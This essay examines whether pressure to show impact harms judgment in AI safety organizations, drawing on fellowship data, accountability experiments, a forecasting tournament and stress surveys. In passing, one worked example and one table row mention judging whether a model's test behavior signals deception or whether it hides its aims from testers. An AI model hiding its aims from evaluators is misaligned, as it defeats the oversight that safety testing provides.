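# Does pressure to show impact impair judgment in AI safety organizations?

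## The claim, its terms and who answers to whom

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether from accidents, misuse or systems pursuing goals nobody intended. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time jobs, up from about 400 in 2022. People in the field work for AI companies, evaluators, governments and nonprofits, and nearly all of them must persuade someone else, such as an executive, a minister or a donor, that their work is making AI less dangerous. This is hard to do within a budget cycle because much of what they hope to achieve is the prevention of a disaster.

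The organizers of AI Safety Camp, a program that puts newcomers into small research teams, were in this position in early 2024. They had 130 participants working on 26 projects. They told potential donors that their personal savings were running out and that without new funding they would have to move on, which would probably end the program. Nobody could know for years whether any of the projects had made AI safer. The organizers had commissioned an outside study, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, and their appeal cited its early result that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for roughly every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

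Pressure to show impact may impair people's judgment about which research to take up, what to report about risk and whether to speak up when they disagree. There is also a good case that the pressure helps. Most of the controlled evidence on either side comes from psychology laboratories and ordinary workplaces, and it applies to AI safety only as far as conditions in those settings resemble a safety team's.

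### What the terms mean

In research on organizations, accountability is a perception. In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) describe it as a person's expectation that an important audience may evaluate their actions, that they may have to explain themselves, and that rewards or penalties depend on the result. The evaluation need never take place. Two researchers with the same contract can therefore feel accountable to different degrees, and a grantee who wrongly believes that a funder counts papers is still accountable for papers in this sense.

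Impact accountability is the expectation of having to show others that one's work has advanced the mission, with consequences if one cannot. Hall and colleagues explain that many researchers reserve the word "accountability" for cases with an outside audience, and call what a person owes to their own values "responsibility". People often join AI safety out of conviction, so they tend to have both. A 2026 essay on the blog Clarity is Courage describes how a career decision in the field can come to feel like "a referendum on whether you're doing enough with your life", which people can feel even when no funder is judging their work.

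Pressure is a looser term that covers anything that pushes a person to deliver, including a rival's progress or a belief that dangerous systems are two years away. Workload is the amount of work relative to the time available, and stress is the strain a person feels when demands exceed their ability to cope. These often occur together, but not always. A researcher with a permanent post may work eighty hours a week and answer to nobody, while a colleague with a light workload may face a review that decides whether they keep their job. In the studies that Hall and colleagues reviewed, accountability was associated with job tension in one case and job satisfaction in another, so evidence about stress cannot replace evidence about accountability.

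Judgment quality is how accurate, well calibrated and responsive to evidence a person's or group's conclusions are. A team is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the claims it holds with 80 percent confidence turn out to be true. A team that works harder or runs twice as many experiments has better judgment only if its beliefs become more accurate or it gives up false ones sooner.

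A safety-focused organization is any group whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from advanced AI. The term includes a safety team within a company that earns its revenue by selling AI, because the team still has to justify itself by the safety mission.

### Who answers to whom

Four kinds of organization do most AI safety work. The table lists each kind's usual audiences and what it stands to lose if it fails to impress them.

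| Kind of organization | Main audiences | What a poor showing can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team inside an AI company | Executives, and behind them the board and investors; product teams | Staff, computing power, a say in whether a model goes out |
| Independent evaluator | Donors or clients; the developers whose models it tests; readers of its findings | Money, access to models, credibility |
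| Government institute | Ministers or agency heads; legislators; the developers whose models it tests | Budget, mandate, cooperation |
| Grant-funded nonprofit or fellowship | Grantmakers; mentors; the organizations that hire its alumni | The next grant |

Safety teams inside AI companies work closest to the commercial decisions they may want to change. In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship program that pairs aspiring safety researchers with established ones, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. Interviewees explained that putting a safety idea into a product at the leading AI companies means reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. A safety team therefore has to satisfy the colleagues responsible for those other qualities as well as its own managers. Internal headcount rules also kept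 some large organizations from taking on more people, even though they had the capacity to do so.

An evaluator needs the cooperation of the company whose product it may have to criticize, which gives that company leverage over it that no donor has. A government institute is in a similar position with developers, and the politicians it answers to can change their priorities after an election.

AI safety nonprofits depend on a small group of grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about hiring, says that there are only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, too few for the work, and that many of them are junior. An applicant they turn down has few other places to apply. In its interview report, MATS thanks three funders by name (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy) and says that without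 them it could neither run its coming programs nor keep staff essential to the report. MATS answers to its funders, and its fellows answer to their mentors and to MATS.

### Short fellowships and repeated selection

The best public figures cover the junior end of the field, which people usually enter through fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. That is about two fellows for every full-time job in the 2025 estimate. This ratio overstates the fellows' share of the work, because it compares everyone who completes a fellowship during a year with the number of jobs at one moment. If the average fellowship lasts three months full time, the fellows do about 500 to 600 person-years of work, which is still a large share of the field's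 total.

MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. According to its guide for applicants (MATS, 2026), fellows usually produce a research plan and then a poster during a first phase of 12 weeks. Those who want to stay apply for an extension of six to twelve months, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of that work. About three quarters continue. Newcomers to a difficult science therefore have about three months to produce work that convinces strangers.

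Other programs work on similar timescales. Pivotal Research (2026) runs a nine-week fellowship in London and can extend strong projects by up to six months. Companies also offer fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced one in April that runs from mid-September to early February. Anthropic has hired over 35 percent of its past fellows to work full time on safety.

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that ought to lead straight to a job. He found that 139 of them (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship in question and 72 had done one after it, including some who did both. Among the six fellowships with more than 50 profiles each, the share who went on to another ranged from 6.9 percent at MATS to 20.2 percent at ERA. Nobody went on to another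 from the two smallest, which had 33 profiles in total. The true rate of repetition may be higher, because Clay estimates that LinkedIn captures only a third to a half of all alumni, and people tend to leave less prestigious programs off their profiles. A reader of the post replied that a second fellowship is no worse than an undergraduate's second internship. That is a fair point, and the data alone don't distinguish people who are exploring from people who haven't found a permanent job.

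There is less data on what happens afterwards. MATS followed up the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research and four were in doctoral programs. Three, or 17 percent, had no job, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percent. Getting into that extension had also required an outside grant, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, but MATS now pays for the extension. By late 2026 MATS reported that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni were working in the field, a figure that does not separate permanent posts from six-month grants.

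These numbers show that many junior people in AI safety face frequent, high-stakes reviews. They are not evidence about senior researchers at AI companies or civil servants in government institutes, whose jobs are usually steadier and whose audiences are different.

### The argument in five steps

The claim that all this damages judgment is a chain of five steps.

1. Safety-focused groups have to show impact in order to keep their money, staff or influence.
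2. Nobody can observe their real impact in time, so proxy measures take its place. A proxy measure is something countable, such as papers or benchmark scores, that stands in for an aim one cannot measure directly.
3. Having to answer for proxy measures when the stakes are high narrows people's thinking and makes bad news costly to report.
4. The effect is large enough to change what people research, whether they dissent, and what companies write in their risk reports, the documents in which a developer states what dangers a model poses and how it handles them.
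5. Other ways of funding, reviewing and managing the work would do better.

The need to show impact and the reliance on proxies are easy to document, and the study that AI Safety Camp commissioned is as clear a case as any. Arb Research looked up 101 people who had attended three of the camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since then and never before. Setting aside those with earlier research experience left eight, or 7.9 percent, whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected. From this came an assumed rate of 5 to 10 percent, and a simple formula:

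cost per new researcher = cost of a camp ÷ (number of participants × share who become researchers)

With 100 participants, a $60,000 camp and a 5 percent rate give a cost of $12,000 per person counted, while a $300,000 camp and a 10 percent rate give $30,000. The other two pairings give $6,000 and $60,000. Arb Research said it could not measure the quality of the research, so the calculation counts a person who goes on to solve an important problem the same as one who adds nothing.

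Fellowships present themselves using similar measures. The MATS application page reports over 215 publications, some 17,000 citations and an "organizational h-index" of 59, meaning that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. The Clarity is Courage essay lists what is easy to count in this kind of work: applications, attendance, completed fellowships, placements, new organizations and money raised. It is much harder to show in an impact report whether someone finds a decent manager and is still doing good work five years later, and the essay raises the concern that the field neglects these outcomes for that reason.

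None of this yet shows that anyone is thinking badly. A researcher can know that citations are a poor guide and still report them because the form requires them. The third step is the psychological claim, and the last two determine how much the argument matters in practice. The argument is also weaker than it feels, because all five steps have to be true. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true, if the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about 33 percent.

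A weaker version of the claim doesn't depend on psychology. If funders simply renew the groups with the best proxy scores, after a few rounds the field will consist of people whose honest interests happen to produce countable results. Its research would be lopsided even though pressure had not worsened anyone's judgment. The remedy would be to change the funders' criteria, not to teach researchers to cope with pressure. Much of what looks like impaired judgment from outside may be this kind of selection.

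### The case for pressure

Defenders of the pressure can accept that groups must show impact and that the measures are crude. They part company over what follows.

Having to report to someone helps people finish things. In the 2024 follow-up by MATS, many participants called their research managers very helpful, citing accountability and project management among their reasons. MATS concluded that it should provide more project management, because researchers left to themselves tend to concentrate on hands-on tasks. About 75 percent of the group published something, even if only a blog post or some code. Clarity is Courage, a more critical essay, says that several residents at a Berkeley program had trouble with senior colleagues who were excellent in an emergency but unreliable at ordinary follow-through, with unclear expectations and dropped tasks. Hall and colleagues cite an older suggestion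 that too little accountability, as in this case, can do as much harm as too much.

Pressure to show results can also lead people to correct mistaken beliefs. Sam Holton, who carried out the study for Arb Research, had expected that virtually all the camp's participants would have gone into AI safety without it. Holton found several clear cases of people who would not have, and admitted being surprised. The camp needed money, so it produced the proxy measure that changed this outsider's mind.

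Without results to go on, funders would still have to choose whom to support, and they would most likely rely on reputation and acquaintance. The employers whom MATS interviewed already rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Countable results have faults, but an outsider without connections can produce them.

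The last argument is urgency. If dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, research that produces results in fifteen is of little use, and a review after three months is a sensible way to move people off projects that are going nowhere. The strength of this argument depends on whether three months of work reveals anything about a project's worth, and employers' testimony counts somewhat against the defenders. Several employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of just four weeks, though only to decide whom to hire.

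The answer may depend a good deal on what reviewers evaluate. Evaluating people only on results (outcome accountability) may have different effects from evaluating how they reached a decision (process accountability), but both camps tend to argue as if accountability varied only in amount.

### What would show that judgment had suffered

The claim is about the quality of conclusions, so testing it requires a standard for judging them. The most direct standard is what later turned out to be true. If a team attaches probabilities to its predictions, one can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. A prediction held at 90 percent scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it does not, and a lower average is better. If the claim is true, teams under heavier impact accountability should score worse than similar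 teams under lighter accountability on the same questions. Equal or better scores would be evidence against the claim.

The field seldom keeps such records. A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up. The person who wrote up MATS's 2025 interviews replied that they had not explicitly done so, though the general picture seemed to have lasted.

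When the truth will stay unknown for years, an experiment can compare people with one another. It could give comparable researchers the same ambiguous safety test, tell half of them that their grant renewal depends on what they conclude, and check whether the two halves interpret it differently. One can also compare what staff believe with what their organization publishes. If engineers privately put the chance of a serious flaw at 30 percent but the organization describes it as negligible in its risk report, the fault lies in the reporting, and the engineers' own judgment may be sound. In every case, the size of the difference matters as well as its direction, because a difference that shows up only in a large laboratory sample may never change a decision about a real model.

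Resignations are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. A researcher may leave because the organization reasons badly, but also after losing an argument in which the organization was right, or because a partner has found work in another city. How happy people are is also weak evidence of how well they reason. Clarity is Courage cites a survey in which strain was common among people in high-impact careers, but tired and anxious people can still weigh evidence correctly, and some are anxious because of what the evidence shows. Fellows gave a recent MATS program an average rating of 9.4 out of 10, which shows only that they liked it.

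Disputed decisions can mislead for another reason. When a company releases a model over the objections of its safety staff and nothing bad happens, both sides can claim to have been right, since a reasonable warning of a one-in-ten danger will be followed by no harm nine times out of ten. To use such a case as evidence, one would have to know what information the decision-makers had and whether they would have interpreted it the same way with less at stake.

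## When having to answer for a judgment improves it and when it does not

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied accountability by telling some participants in an experiment that they will have to explain their answers and comparing them with participants who are told nothing. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has shaped much of this research. He thinks the effect of accountability depends on who must answer to whom, for what and under what rules, so it makes little sense to ask whether accountability in general improves judgment. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it or strengthens it.

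### How people respond to an audience

In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock described to the journalist Julie Beck the main ways people respond to having to answer for a judgment. People who don't know what their audience thinks can't adjust their position to match, so they do best to prepare by imagining the objections a reasonable person might raise. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. People who do know what their audience thinks can take the easier option of moving toward that view. Some do this deliberately and return to their old opinion once the audience has gone, while others drift without noticing. People who have already said or done something they cannot take back tend to look for reasons why they were right and their critics wrong, instead of testing their position. This defensive bolstering makes people more extreme and more rigid, and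 Tetlock's example is Lyndon Johnson during the Vietnam War.

Suppose a researcher has to decide whether a model's odd behavior in a safety test is a sign of deception or a flaw in the test. She has the same evidence and the same amount of accountability in each of three cases. If she doesn't know which answer her reviewer expects, she benefits from writing down both explanations and looking for a further test that would distinguish them. If she knows that her funder regards deception as the main danger, she may accept that explanation on thinner evidence. If she published a paper last year that treated the same behavior as deception, she has her own reputation to defend.

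Accountability should therefore help when people respect the audience, don't know its views and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". Beck notes from Tetlock's published reviews that it also helps if people believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. According to the same reviews, people who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more strongly or stop making an effort. Tetlock told Beck that only quite specialized forms of accountability make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgment.

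Ordinary reviews in AI safety often fail these conditions. The field has only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide, so an applicant can probably find out what any one of them believes. A safety team usually knows whether its executives want to release a model. A MATS fellow writes a research plan early on, and by the time reviewers judge the resulting work, it is hard for the fellow to admit that the plan was a mistake. The double-blind review that MATS uses for extensions helps in part, because fellows who don't know who the reviewers are can't tailor the work to them, though they can still guess what the field as a whole admires.

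There is some evidence that professionals favor information their audience will accept. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) staged a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account, research and creative staff from several real agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A meeting about whether to release an AI model has a similar mix of people, since the research, product and policy staff each report to somebody different.

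The experimental evidence for bolstering is less secure than its fame suggests. One classic source is Barry Staw's 1976 study of how personal responsibility for a decision affects people's commitment to it when it goes badly. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated that work in preregistered form, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis before seeing the data, and only partially supported Staw's findings.

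### What the experiments add up to

The widest survey, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019), summarizes 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. It reports that accountability has many desirable effects on people's decisions and behavior, which is in some tension with Tetlock's remark that most forms of accountability do no good.

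Both can be right if experimenters mostly test the favorable forms of accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory studies of accountability for one's reasoning deliberately don't tell participants what their evaluators consider good reasoning. This is close to Tetlock's unknown audience, but few employers or funders deliberately hide what they want.

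Accountability can also do harm. Hall and colleagues list studies that linked it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Few studies have tested accountability in actual workplaces. It is often recommended as a way to reduce discrimination, but *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) is the first field experiment on whether it does so at work.

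Thomas Schillemans, a professor of public governance at Utrecht University, tried to study accountability in conditions closer to professional work. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), he notes that 83 percent of the earlier experiments took place in laboratories, that 73 percent used students, and that accountability affects students more than it affects professionals. His participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semipublic organization, half suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it and half suggesting the opposite. They could not take notes or look back. They then estimated the likelihood of mismanagement and justified the estimate from memory.

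The first two groups were 86 students and 77 professional regulators. Some of them received a message that others would assess their judgment, but many overlooked it, and it had no effect. The third group was 85 judges and other legal professionals. Schillemans made the accountability hard to miss by telling some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. Those who were told this remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual errors than colleagues who were not, but they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other instead of listing points.

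Schillemans's experiment is the best one on people whose work resembles an AI evaluator's. It suggests that an evaluator who expects to discuss a long test log with knowledgeable colleagues will probably read it more carefully. It does not show whether the evaluator will reach a better conclusion, because the case had no correct answer to check verdicts against. The participants also risked only embarrassment.

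### Judging results or judging reasoning

Many psychologists came to believe that accountability impairs judgment when people have to answer for their results (outcome accountability), but not when they have to answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability).

An influential experiment supporting this view is Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation strategies* (1992). It compared six ways of reducing escalating commitment, the tendency to put more money into a losing course of action because one has already put money into it. Two of the six involved accountability. People who had to answer for how they decided escalated less, while people who had to answer for the outcome tended to escalate more. This fits the idea of defensive bolstering, because someone judged only on the result can justify the first investment only by making it succeed. If the same holds in AI safety, a team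 that must show its funder a success will stay too long with a research agenda that has stopped working.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants for probability estimates about other people's attitudes, a task closer to a risk assessor's work. Process accountability made the estimates better calibrated in one experiment and made participants better at telling true cases from false ones in another. It did not make the estimates more accurate overall, and people who had to explain their process also took more irrelevant information into account. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, since it adds an incentive but no advice. Patil and colleagues describe a related explanation: having to answer for results raises stress past the point where it helps, while people who answer for their process feel safe as long as they can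 defend their procedure.

Simonson and Staw's experiment on escalation has not replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They tried again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability than the original had used, and again found no effect.

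Researchers in Berlin and Basel then asked whether process accountability is any better than none. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Some participants had to justify their estimates in 20 randomly chosen rounds out of 250 practice rounds, in enough detail for a stranger to reproduce them. The features combined by multiplication in Berlin (144 people) and by addition in Basel (110 people). Having to justify an estimate made people slightly less confident just afterward, but no more accurate in either city. Everyone earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group was in a sense accountable for results. Still, the finding suggests that where process accountability has beaten outcome accountability, it may be because outcome accountability made judgment worse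 rather than because explaining oneself improved it.

Patil and colleagues raise another doubt about the older experiments. Participants in the process groups usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests that someone values their opinion. Those in the outcome groups often got no conversation, just a bonus for good answers. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from being treated with respect. Changing "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain" may be enough to alter the effect.

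They also warn that real organizations have settled ideas about what good procedure looks like, so employees who answer for their procedure can protect themselves by following the accepted one even when it is defective. An AI evaluator who has run every test on the company's checklist has a strong defense if something goes wrong, whether or not the checklist covered the danger.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

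*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues including Tetlock (2017), is the most serious challenge to the case against outcome accountability. Most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew. Chang and colleagues used a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could revise their probabilities until each question closed.

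All of the volunteers took a 90-minute course in forecasting. It taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened before and to go back over their mistakes. The researchers then assigned them at random to three kinds of accountability:

- Outcome-accountable forecasters heard that only accuracy counted. They received accuracy scores when a question closed, about three times a month.
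- Process-accountable forecasters heard that only the quality of their reasoning counted. They received a monthly score out of 100. Half came from measures of activity, such as how often they updated and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the competition, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course.
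- Hybrid accountability means being evaluated on both results and reasoning. Forecasters in this group received both scores, with equal weight.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gap between forecast and outcome for every possible answer to a question. A forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance to "yes" and 25 percent to "no" gets this score if the answer is yes:

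(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If the answer is no, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. A simpler version squares only the error on "yes", so its scores are half as large.

The score rewards honesty. If someone believes that the chance of an event is p but reports q, the score they should expect on average is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

The first part reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. The second part penalizes misreporting and disappears only when q equals p. Someone who believes 75 percent and says so can expect a score of 0.375. Exaggerating to 90 percent or hedging to 60 percent raises the expected score to 0.42, which is worse.

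The table shows the mean scores. The last column converts each one into the fixed probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer, on two-answer questions, to get the same score.

| Group | Mean Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process accountability | 0.330 | 59% |
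| Separate comparison: outcome accountability | 0.282 | 62% |
| Separate comparison: no accountability | 0.411 | 55% |

Outcome accountability did best. Individual forecasters held accountable for outcomes were about as accurate as those held accountable for process on questions from early in the season, but more accurate on later ones. This may explain why outcome accountability had looked bad in one-hour experiments. People who have to find out for themselves what works need more time than that.

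The gap is smaller than it looks in the table. For those figures, Chang and colleagues averaged the probabilities given by everyone in a group and scored the average, which cancels out much of the individual error. When they compared individuals, process-accountable forecasters had Brier scores that were worse by 0.018, a barely statistically significant difference, and a second measure of accuracy showed no significant difference. Hybrid and outcome accountability were indistinguishable at the individual level.

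The experiment tested only one version of each accountability system. Outcome-accountable forecasters got feedback on their scores about three times as often as the process group. The process score relied partly on proxy measures, namely counts of activity, though the researchers had picked them because they correlated with accuracy in earlier years. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they had one chance to design each system and that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's methods were more accurate, so it is unclear why the process group, which had the most reason to use them, came last.

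The comparison with no accountability produced the largest difference but is the least reliable part of the study. The forecasters in this group used a separate platform, had come to the tournament through media coverage and faced fewer entry requirements. The paper describes assignment to the group as random in its account of the participants but as non-random in its results section. The group also received no training, though this probably doesn't explain the difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters without training did as well as those with it (0.269 against 0.277). The lack of feedback on the group's forecasts is a more serious problem. People who never learn how they are doing have little chance to improve, so the gap between 0.411 and 0.282 may owe as much to feedback as to accountability.

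Process accountability had one clear advantage in sharing knowledge. Other forecasters who read an explanation from the process group changed their own predictions 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group and 8.2 percent for the outcome group. These changes were improvements 85 percent of the time. The average gain in accuracy per change was about the same for all three groups, so process accountability made people more persuasive but didn't make their advice better.

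### Whether the kind of task matters

The tournament and the older experiments may also conflict because they set different kinds of problem. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted an outcome from several clues. When each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability. When the meaning of one clue depended on another, that advantage disappeared. Having to explain their reasoning encourages people to weigh each clue separately, which works only if the clues don't depend on one another.

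In many judgments about AI risk, the importance of one factor depends on the others. A model's skill at breaking into computers matters much more if the model also has internet access and nobody is watching it, and a score that adds up points for each factor won't reflect this. Evidence from de Langhe and colleagues suggests that asking assessors to justify such judgments step by step works no better than judging the assessors on results.

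A later meta-analysis seems to confirm the pattern. In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), nursing researchers at the University of Haifa pooled the results of nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations on complex tasks, while process accountability did better by 0.96 on simple tasks.

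These effects are large, but they deserve little weight. Only three experiments counted as simple and six as complex, and results within each set varied far more than chance would explain. The complex set includes both the forecasting tournament and the work of de Langhe and colleagues, so it does not independently support either. The sample sizes listed for the nine experiments add up to 1,362, but the stated total is 1,080, and the same pair of numbers is listed for two unrelated studies.

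The complexity ratings are also hard to apply to research. Two doctoral candidates in nursing made them, and they gave the lowest possible rating to inventing ideas for new products. Of the nine tasks, that one is probably the most like thinking up a research project. Anyone using the meta-analysis to choose a review system for AI safety researchers would first have to decide whether coming up with ideas is a simple task.

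### Which AI safety work resembles forecasting

Chang and colleagues suggest that their setting was unusually good for learning from results. Forecasters faced more than 130 questions, each with a definite answer, and repeatedly learned how they had done. The scoring rule also gave them no reason to prefer one answer to another. Some AI safety tasks have these features, but the most important ones mostly lack them.

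| Task | When the answer arrives | Resemblance to the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a new model's score on a test of dangerous abilities before running it | Days or weeks | Close |
| Predicting whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month | A month, if they try hard | Close |
| Predicting whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the work | Months, if anyone repeats it | Partial |
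| Judging whether a model is hiding its aims from its testers | Perhaps never | Weak |
| Choosing research that will matter in five years | Years, with no view of what the alternative would have produced | Weak |
| Estimating the chance that releasing a model leads to a catastrophe | Only if the catastrophe happens | Very weak |

The tournament is a good reason to keep score on the tasks near the top of the table. A team that forecasts its own test results could face dozens of questions a year and learn from each. The stakes would still differ from the tournament's, because a researcher may risk a job rather than a poor score. But nothing in the experiments suggests that being scored on such questions would make a researcher's judgment worse over time, and the tournament suggests that it would help.

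The tournament gives much less support to the way funders and managers usually ask for results. In the work of Chang and colleagues, "outcome" means whether the forecast came true, whereas an AI safety grantee answers for proxies such as papers, citations or placements. A researcher can do well on all of these while being wrong about AI. Impact accountability therefore often lacks the check against what actually happened that made outcome accountability work in the tournament. In this respect, a review based on publications is closer to the half of the process score that counted updates and links.

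Judgments about rare disasters are also hard to assess, even with a perfect scoring rule. Suppose the true chance that a model causes a certain kind of serious harm is 1 percent. One assessor says 1 percent and another says 0.1 percent. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred no harm occurs, and the assessor who understated the danger tenfold gets the better score. On average, the understatement worsens the score by 2 × (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00016 points, which is less than a three-hundredth of the gap between the outcome and process groups in the tournament. An organization would need a very long record of similar cases to tell these two assessors apart. It would learn more by scoring them on questions with less lopsided odds, such as whether the model will pass particular tests, and trusting the better forecaster on rare events too. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that skill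 at one kind of question carries over to the other.

Honesty is also harder to secure outside a tournament. A Brier score makes reporting one's real belief the best strategy only if the score is all the forecaster cares about. A company's risk assessor may also care whether the launch goes ahead, and a nonprofit's researcher may know that an alarming estimate will attract attention and a reassuring one will not. These motives can bias an estimate up or down, and a penalty of a few hundredths of a point is unlikely to outweigh them.

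When the answer won't be known in time, reviewers can only look at the reasoning or at proxies. The evidence that reviewing people's reasoning improves their conclusions is thin, given the failed replication and the null results from Berlin and Basel. There is hardly any evidence either way for research itself. In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation from Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga notes that few studies have examined accountability and creative problem solving, and Chang and colleagues say their results may not cover creative work.

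The case for process accountability is stronger when a group has to pool what its members know. An interpretability researcher, who studies the internal workings of a model, may notice something that the team writing the safety tests has missed, but this helps only if that team understands the explanation and acts on it. In the tournament, people who had to defend their reasoning were better at getting others to act on it. Readers could rely on their explanations because the writers had no stake in whether the answer was yes or no. The staff who write a company's risk report often do have a stake, and practice at explaining themselves would make them more convincing even when they were wrong.

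## How common stress is in AI safety work and what stress does to decisions

The forecasters in the tournament risked only a poor score. People in AI safety often believe that far more depends on their work, and many find this wearing. The most direct figures come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, and his team. It covered people working on AI, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare, and community building in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Greenberg described the results in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems.

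Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was difficulty switching off after work (68 percent), followed by imposter syndrome (60 percent), some experience of burnout (59 percent), guilt (56 percent) and anxiety or worry (54 percent). Just over half (52 percent) thought these challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness or productivity, and 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, also spoke to therapists who treat people in this line of work, and some described "a kind of chronic, low-grade emergency state".

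### What a sample of 80 can show

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway. Rodriguez puts the total at about 80 in her summary of the interview. If they were a random sample, the margin of error for a share p among n people would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 52 percent of 80 people, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true share would probably lie between 41 and 63 percent. Even at the low end of that range, strain would not be rare.

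People chose whether to answer, however, and a survey about psychological difficulties may attract those who have some. If people whose effectiveness had suffered were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a result of 52 percent would mean that only 35 percent of the whole group had the problem. The bias could also run the other way, since exhausted people may ignore surveys and those who have quit are hard to reach. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The published figures combine AI safety with animal welfare and other causes, so they don't show whether people in AI safety fare better or worse than those in the other fields.

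The survey didn't measure judgment, which is a larger problem for the claim about judgment. Rodriguez's summary lists judgment among the things that constant fear harms, but this is Greenberg's view of how fear works rather than a survey result.

The survey also doesn't identify what causes the strain. People may lie awake because a grant is about to run out or because they expect AI to kill their children. Greenberg mentioned another possible cause, the belief that working harder than anyone else will earn admiration. Rodriguez recognized this in herself. She had thought she wanted to work harder only for impact, but admitted that part of her wanted her manager to notice.

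Critics of the survey have compared its results with figures for early-career academics. In various academic surveys, 42 percent had frequent imposter thoughts, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, and 78 percent ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns. The comparison is loose, because the questions differed and a chatbot found the figures. Even so, it suggests that long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs, which are also common in universities, may contribute more to strain in AI safety than the burden of trying to prevent a catastrophe.

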